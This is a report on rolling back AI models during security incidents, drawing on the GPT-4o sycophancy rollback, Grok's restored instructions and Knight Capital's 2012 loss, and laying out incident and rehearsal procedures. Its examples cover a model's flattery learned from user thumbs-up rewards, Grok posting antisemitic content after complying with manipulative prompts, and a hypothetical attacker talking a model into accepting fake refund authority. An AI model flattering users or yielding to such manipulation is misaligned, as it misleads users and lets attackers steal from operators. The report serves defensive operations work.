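| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

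The update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy.

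OpenAI had no such test result for the restored version either. It knew how that version behaved in ordinary use and judged it more balanced, but staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Similarly, when an attack is new, a security rollback restores a version that has not been tested against it.

### The emergency prompt

Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared the prompts from before and after the Sunday night change, using copies that somebody had extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier prompt instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

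An OpenAI employee first blamed the launch prompt for the problem. OpenAI later said that the launch prompt's line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. If engineers had relied on the first explanation, they might have changed only the prompt and left the faulty weights in service.

OpenAI wrote the emergency prompt for the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. An operator that restores an older version has to remove any emergency prompt written for the newer one or test the older version with it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists further changes to system prompts among the company's next steps, but OpenAI doesn't explain in either of its two accounts whether the emergency prompt stayed in place after the rollback.

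A leftover line could do more harm in the shop's support system. Suppose attackers are getting refunds through version 7, and on Saturday night an engineer adds a line telling the model to refuse every message that mentions a refund. Version 6 handles refunds safely, but it will turn away honest customers if the line is still there after the rollback. The line also makes the restored system an untested bundle, which the deployment rule would block from starting.

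Old instructions can also return by accident. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that a change to other code had restored "deprecated" instructions, which were no longer meant for use. They were live for 16 hours. xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had complied too readily with users' prompts and was open to manipulation. That makes this case closer to a security failure than OpenAI's.

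It isn't clear how old those instructions were. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder describes the outdated instruction in almost the same words. xAI says it has since removed the deprecated code. An operator who archives old prompts for rollbacks should store them where the live service can't load them unless they pass the deployment rule.

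### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, is the clearest software case of code being rolled back while its inputs were not. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A yes-or-no marker on each order, called a flag, had once switched it on.

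Engineers wrote new code for a trading programme that was due to start on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's flag to switch it on. They installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market even after it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted.

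While trying to stop this, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers also contained Power Peg, so the flagged orders that kept arriving now activated it there too. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, this would have raised the share of flagged orders that triggered the fault from one in eight to all of them. The SEC found that removing the code made the problem worse but did not estimate how much of the loss it caused. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

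The same mistake can happen with a model that uses tools. Suppose version 6 of the shop's system gives refund amounts in cents and version 7 gives them in dollars, and engineers changed the billing tool to match version 7. If they restore version 6 but not the earlier billing tool, the system will write "2000" for a $20 refund and the tool will pay out $2,000, even though the weights are intact and may have passed every adversarial test. To prevent this, the manifest should include the format each tool expects.

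Power Peg had also stopped being a good version without anyone noticing. In 2003, it counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counting to an earlier point in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. An old model can lose a defence in a similar way. If engineers move a check on refund amounts from a shared gateway into the software that runs version 7, rolling back to version 6 will remove that check, even though none of version 6's files have changed.

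From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight also had no procedure to guide staff through an incident. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

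Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineering blog post, warns readers not to treat the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The SEC wrote the order to establish that Knight had broken a rule on market access. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013) to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The order is good evidence of what the engineers did, but it doesn't explain what they could see at the time or why removing the new code seemed sensible. The SEC's view that a second technician's check could have averted the losses is a judgement about events that didn't happen.

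### Separate teams and schedules

In many companies, one team releases the model, another maintains the filters and a third runs the tests. When something goes wrong, each team knows what it changed, but perhaps nobody has a list of all the changes.

The three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were hard to diagnose because each affected different customers at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made diagnosis harder. One changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the idle-session bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used.

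When changes overlap, it's hard to know which date to roll back to. Suppose that on 1 April Anthropic's engineers had returned the whole product to its 25 March state. That would have removed the idle-session bug introduced on 26 March, but kept the lower reasoning effort that began on 4 March. Customers would still have complained, and the engineers might have concluded that the rollback had failed. A single timestamped log of all teams' changes would let engineers compare the start of each complaint with everything that changed just before it.

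Emergency changes are the most likely to be missing from such a log, because people make them in a hurry. Even a recorded change can have effects nobody knows about. The workaround in Anthropic's serving code, for example, was hiding a second fault. It helps to give every emergency change an owner, a written reason and a review date, and to test the system with and without the change before removing it.

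Teams also need to know who can decide to roll back a model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to dangerous behaviour in released models, recommends writing down who has this authority and deciding who takes over if senior people can't be reached. It describes the cord on Toyota's production line that lets any worker stop the line, and a version at Amazon that lets customer-service staff withdraw a faulty product from sale.

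A model operator could let any engineer on duty switch off a tool or restrict the service, because colleagues can easily reverse that. Restoring an older version is riskier, as Knight found, so it's reasonable to require approval from someone who has seen the test record. *Deployment Corrections* is a proposal, and its model incidents are invented, so it doesn't show that companies with such plans recover faster.

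### When the old version isn't available

A company that uses a model through a supplier's API can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old version. Suppliers retire older models because each one takes up accelerators and staff time. The company may not notice that the old version has been retired, because its live system uses a newer one.

*Deployment Corrections* suggests that developers who withdraw a dangerous model may also need to withdraw earlier versions if they aren't sure that going back would solve the problem. If its supplier did this, the shop could lose its current version and its fallback on the same day.

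In another of its examples, a developer keeps the newest model available to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. For a customer such as the shop, the developer would be rolling back only the weights, and nothing at the shop would change.

A customer can prepare for the supplier retiring a fallback model by recording each fallback's retirement date in the manifest and choosing a replacement well before then. Where the supplier allows it, the customer can also request a fixed version by its full name, so that a withdrawn model produces an error instead of being silently replaced. It can also keep a fallback that doesn't depend on the supplier, such as scripted replies or human staff. This report has no documented case of a retired version blocking a security rollback, so these suggestions come from reasoning about how such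 services work.

An operator that holds its own weights may still lack spare accelerators to run them. OpenAI said its rollback took about 24 hours so that it could manage stability and avoid new problems. It did not say whether capacity was a limit, but it had a lot of traffic to move, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

Rollback time matters more when attackers are active. In the earlier example, the shop faced 1,000 attacks a day, of which 4 per cent succeeded against version 7 and 1 per cent against version 6. With an instant rollback, 10 attacks would succeed in the first day. If the shop moved its traffic back to version 6 at a steady rate over 24 hours, about 25 would succeed. Without a rollback, 40 would.

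Operators can make room for the old version by reducing demand. *Deployment Corrections* lists capping the number of prompts and users as one way to contain an incident. If the shop's 20 copies of the model are fully busy and it temporarily cuts traffic by a quarter, five copies are free to load version 6 without further delays for the remaining customers. The cap also slows attackers who rely on many attempts. Some of the shop's customers have to wait or get a simpler service, so the operator should choose in advance which requests to turn away first.

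### Restricted weights and dangerous tests

Security rules can slow an emergency rollback. The NSA and its partners advise operators to put model weights under two-person control, so no one can access them alone. This protects against theft and sabotage, but an engineer who finds a fault late on a Sunday, as OpenAI did, can't load the old weights without a colleague.

If each authorised person has a 70 per cent chance of answering within 15 minutes on a Sunday night, the chance of reaching at least two is about 78 per cent with three authorised people and about 99 per cent with six. But each additional person is someone else an attacker could bribe or impersonate. A formal on-call rota would raise the chance of reaching two without adding people.

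The on-call engineer may also lack access to the adversarial tests. An operator has good reason to let only a few people read them, because they may contain attacks that still work or questions about weapons and malware. This report has no public example of restricted access delaying a rollback, but Anthropic had a closely similar problem with bugs in summer 2025. Its limits on when engineers can see customers' conversations kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

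Most engineers don't need to read the attacks to run them. The test team can set up a service that takes a bundle's hash, runs the priority suite in an isolated environment, and returns only the number of attempts and successes. The engineer on duty can then start a test at any hour, and the attacks stay with the test team. If the new attack that caused the emergency isn't in the suite yet, somebody with access has to add it, so the rota should include a tester.

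### Conversations and memory from the bad version

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between turns, so the software resends the earlier messages each time, including the model's replies. If version 6 replaces version 7 in the middle of a conversation, it receives version 7's replies as if they were its own. If an attacker has already got version 7 to accept that he is a manager who can approve refunds, version 6 may continue on that basis, even though it might never have accepted the claim itself.

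Long-term memory can carry the problem into later conversations because it passes on notes from earlier ones. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Any notes that ChatGPT saved during the four days of the bad update could have affected later replies. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't mention whether it reviewed those notes.

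Routing can also keep the bad version in use. Sending follow-up messages to the same server as the first, as Anthropic did in 2025, stops a conversation from switching between versions during a rollback. But if only new conversations go to version 6, an attacker can keep an old conversation open and keep using version 7 until its servers are shut down.

The operator has several ways to deal with old conversations and notes:

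| Option | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let open conversations finish on the bad version | Customers notice nothing | Attackers can keep the bad version in use |
| Move conversations with their full history | Customers can continue | The old version reads replies and planted text from the bad one |
| Move only the customer's own messages | Removes the bad version's replies | Keeps any attack that the customer wrote, and the model may lose track of what it agreed |
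| End all conversations and start again | Removes the history completely | Customers repeat themselves, and unfinished tasks may be lost |
| Set aside memory written since the bad release | Stops planted notes from returning | Honest customers lose recent information |

*Deployment Corrections* lists session resets among its restrictions, mainly to limit how much earlier material a model can use. But clearing history can disrupt work in progress. With Claude Code's idle-session bug, if a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current task. A refund system that loses its history between sending a payment and recording it might pay twice. It's safer to let current actions finish, block new ones, and then reset the conversation.

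The shop can choose according to the risk. Conversations about opening hours can move with their history, but those involving refunds should start again, and staff should check any refund that version 7 approved but didn't pay. Memory is easier to manage if the software records which version wrote each note and when. Engineers can then set aside suspect notes without deleting them and return the harmless ones later.

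### Backups and deletion

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners makes two adjacent recommendations that seem to conflict. Operators should use immutable backup storage for every object, especially logs, but they should also plan for the "irretrievable deletion" of components such as training and validation models or cryptographic keys once a process that exposed them has finished.

An operator can't both keep and delete the same copy of a model. The agencies probably had different copies in mind, since they advise deletion at the end of a process that exposes data and models. On this reading, an operator keeps the sealed archive of version 6 and deletes the unencrypted copy that testers loaded on Tuesday. But the agencies don't explain this, and a team that follows only the deletion advice could delete the copy it needs for a rollback.

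Encryption helps reconcile the two. The same guidance recommends keeping encrypted copies of each release and storing the keys elsewhere. If each release has its own key, the operator can make a release's backup unreadable by destroying its key, without altering the storage. Destroying a key can't be undone, so the operator should first check that no current plan relies on that release and require two people to approve the step.

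NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) builds on the earlier document and covers the data used to train and run AI systems. Its ten practices include signing trusted revisions of data and deleting data securely, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025). These two practices can also conflict after poisoning. Signed revisions help engineers find the last release trained on clean data, but nobody can inspect an old dataset for poison if the operator has already deleted it.

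One workable policy sets a different rule for each kind of item:

| Item | What to keep | What to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle that may still return to service | A sealed, encrypted copy, its key and its test records | Unencrypted working copies, after each use |
| Bundle with stolen or poisoned weights | One sealed copy for investigators, and an entry on the revocation list | Every copy that a server could load |
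| Retired bundle | The manifest, hashes and test records | The key to the weights |
| Customers' conversations | Those needed for the investigation, until a fixed date | The rest, under the normal privacy rules |

The hashes and test records should outlast the weights because they take up little space and remain useful. If somebody later finds an unlabelled copy of version 3 on an old server, its hash will identify it, and its test record will list the attacks that succeeded against it.

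### An incident procedure

The following steps combine the guidance with what went wrong in these cases. No source here reports an operator testing the whole sequence.

1. Contain the damage. The engineer on duty switches off the affected tool, tightens the rate limits or restricts who can use the service. Keeping the service open for trusted customers may not be safe. In one invented scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a developer rejects this because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Before changing anything else, the engineer saves the logs and the manifest of the running bundle, and the teams stop all other releases.

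2. Choose a candidate. Engineers use the shared log to work out when the fault began, and look for a bundle from before that date which isn't on the revocation list. After poisoning, the relevant date is when the bad data entered the training set. If the old bundles share the weakness, the operator has to fix forward or keep part of the service closed.

3. Verify it. The deployment software checks the files against the manifest, and the signatures and revocation list. An engineer then checks what surrounds the bundle, including tool formats, flags on incoming requests, search indexes and shared services. This is the check that might have warned Knight's engineers. Any emergency change that has to stay makes a new bundle, which needs its own manifest and test.

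4. Run the priority tests. Testers attack the candidate on the real serving stack, with its filters on, and spend some time adapting the new attack to it. They should agree the pass mark before they see any results, because a team under pressure will be tempted to accept whatever number appears.

5. Shift traffic in stages. The first requests come from staff and test accounts, followed by a small share of customers. Each server reports the hash of the bundle it is running, and the software counts the servers that report the right one. If seven out of eight match, the engineers stop and fix the eighth. They also watch the number of refused requests, since a filter set too strictly can look like a successful defence.

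6. Handle live state. The team needs to choose its rules for open conversations and memory before step 5, because the first customer to move may bring a history along. Once all new traffic goes to the restored version, engineers close the remaining conversations on the bad version, shut down its servers and set aside suspect notes. Staff review payments and other actions that the bad version began.

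7. Run the full tests. The restored bundle stays under tighter limits until it has passed the full suite. If it fails, the operator withdraws the affected functions and doesn't argue about whether the failure matters. The testers also add a test for whatever caused the incident, as OpenAI did for sycophancy after its rollback.

8. Record the result. The test team signs the new results, and the security team adds the bad bundle to the revocation list if it shouldn't return. The record should also include the times of each decision, every emergency change and whether someone has removed it, and a date by which the operator expects to replace the restored version.

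Some steps can run at the same time. One engineer can load version 6 onto spare servers while another checks tool formats and a third runs the first ten attacks. Containment always comes first, because it limits the harm while the rest of the team works out what happened.

### What a rehearsal should measure

*Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers train staff to respond to likely and severe incidents, and also to ones that don't match any plan. Rehearsals should time how long staff take to notice a problem and decide to roll back, as well as how long it takes to switch versions. About four days passed between the full release of the GPT-4o update and the end of the rollback, and the rollback itself took only one of them. At Knight, the first warning email came about an hour and a half before the losses began. A rehearsal should therefore start with an ambiguous alert or a few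 customer complaints rather than with an order to roll back.

| What to measure | What a poor result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Time from the first sign of trouble to containment | Staff ignore the alert, or don't know that they may act |
| Time from containment to a decision | The people with authority or access can't be reached |
| Time to find, verify and load the old bundle | Files are missing, a supplier has retired the version, or there is no capacity |
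| Differences between the running bundle and its manifest | Some settings or servers did not go back |
| Priority test results compared with the stored record | The record no longer describes the system |
| Requests delayed or wrongly refused during the switch | The old version can't handle the current traffic |
| Open conversations and memory notes left unchecked | The bad version still influences replies |
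| Test data, accounts and settings left behind afterwards | The rehearsal has created a new fault |

In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend trial of its disaster recovery plan. When trading began on Monday morning, one of its desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check for test data to its checklist and changed the quoting system, but the SEC criticised it for not reviewing more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system.

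The organiser can make a rehearsal more informative by planting faults. For example, she might leave one server on the wrong version, change a filter threshold by hand, or ask the person who holds the test keys not to answer the phone. She can then count how many of these faults the team finds before it declares the rollback complete. She needs a private list of the faults, and somebody has to check afterwards that each one is gone.

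When a rollback rehearsal includes dangerous attacks, the shop should run it on separate servers with invented customers, because restoring an old version in public could expose real accounts. But a separate copy won't show whether the real system has enough accelerators or how a rollback affects live conversations. The shop can test both by moving a small share of low-risk traffic to a fallback that has recently passed its tests, with the refund tool switched off.

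A few successful rehearsals don't prove much. If the procedure fails one time in five, three rehearsals would still all succeed about half the time. Rehearsing whenever the fallback changes gives more data and tests the version that engineers would restore. Repeated rehearsals also reveal changes in loading time. If the old bundle took 20 minutes to load in March and takes 70 in September, the operator can find out why before an attack begins.
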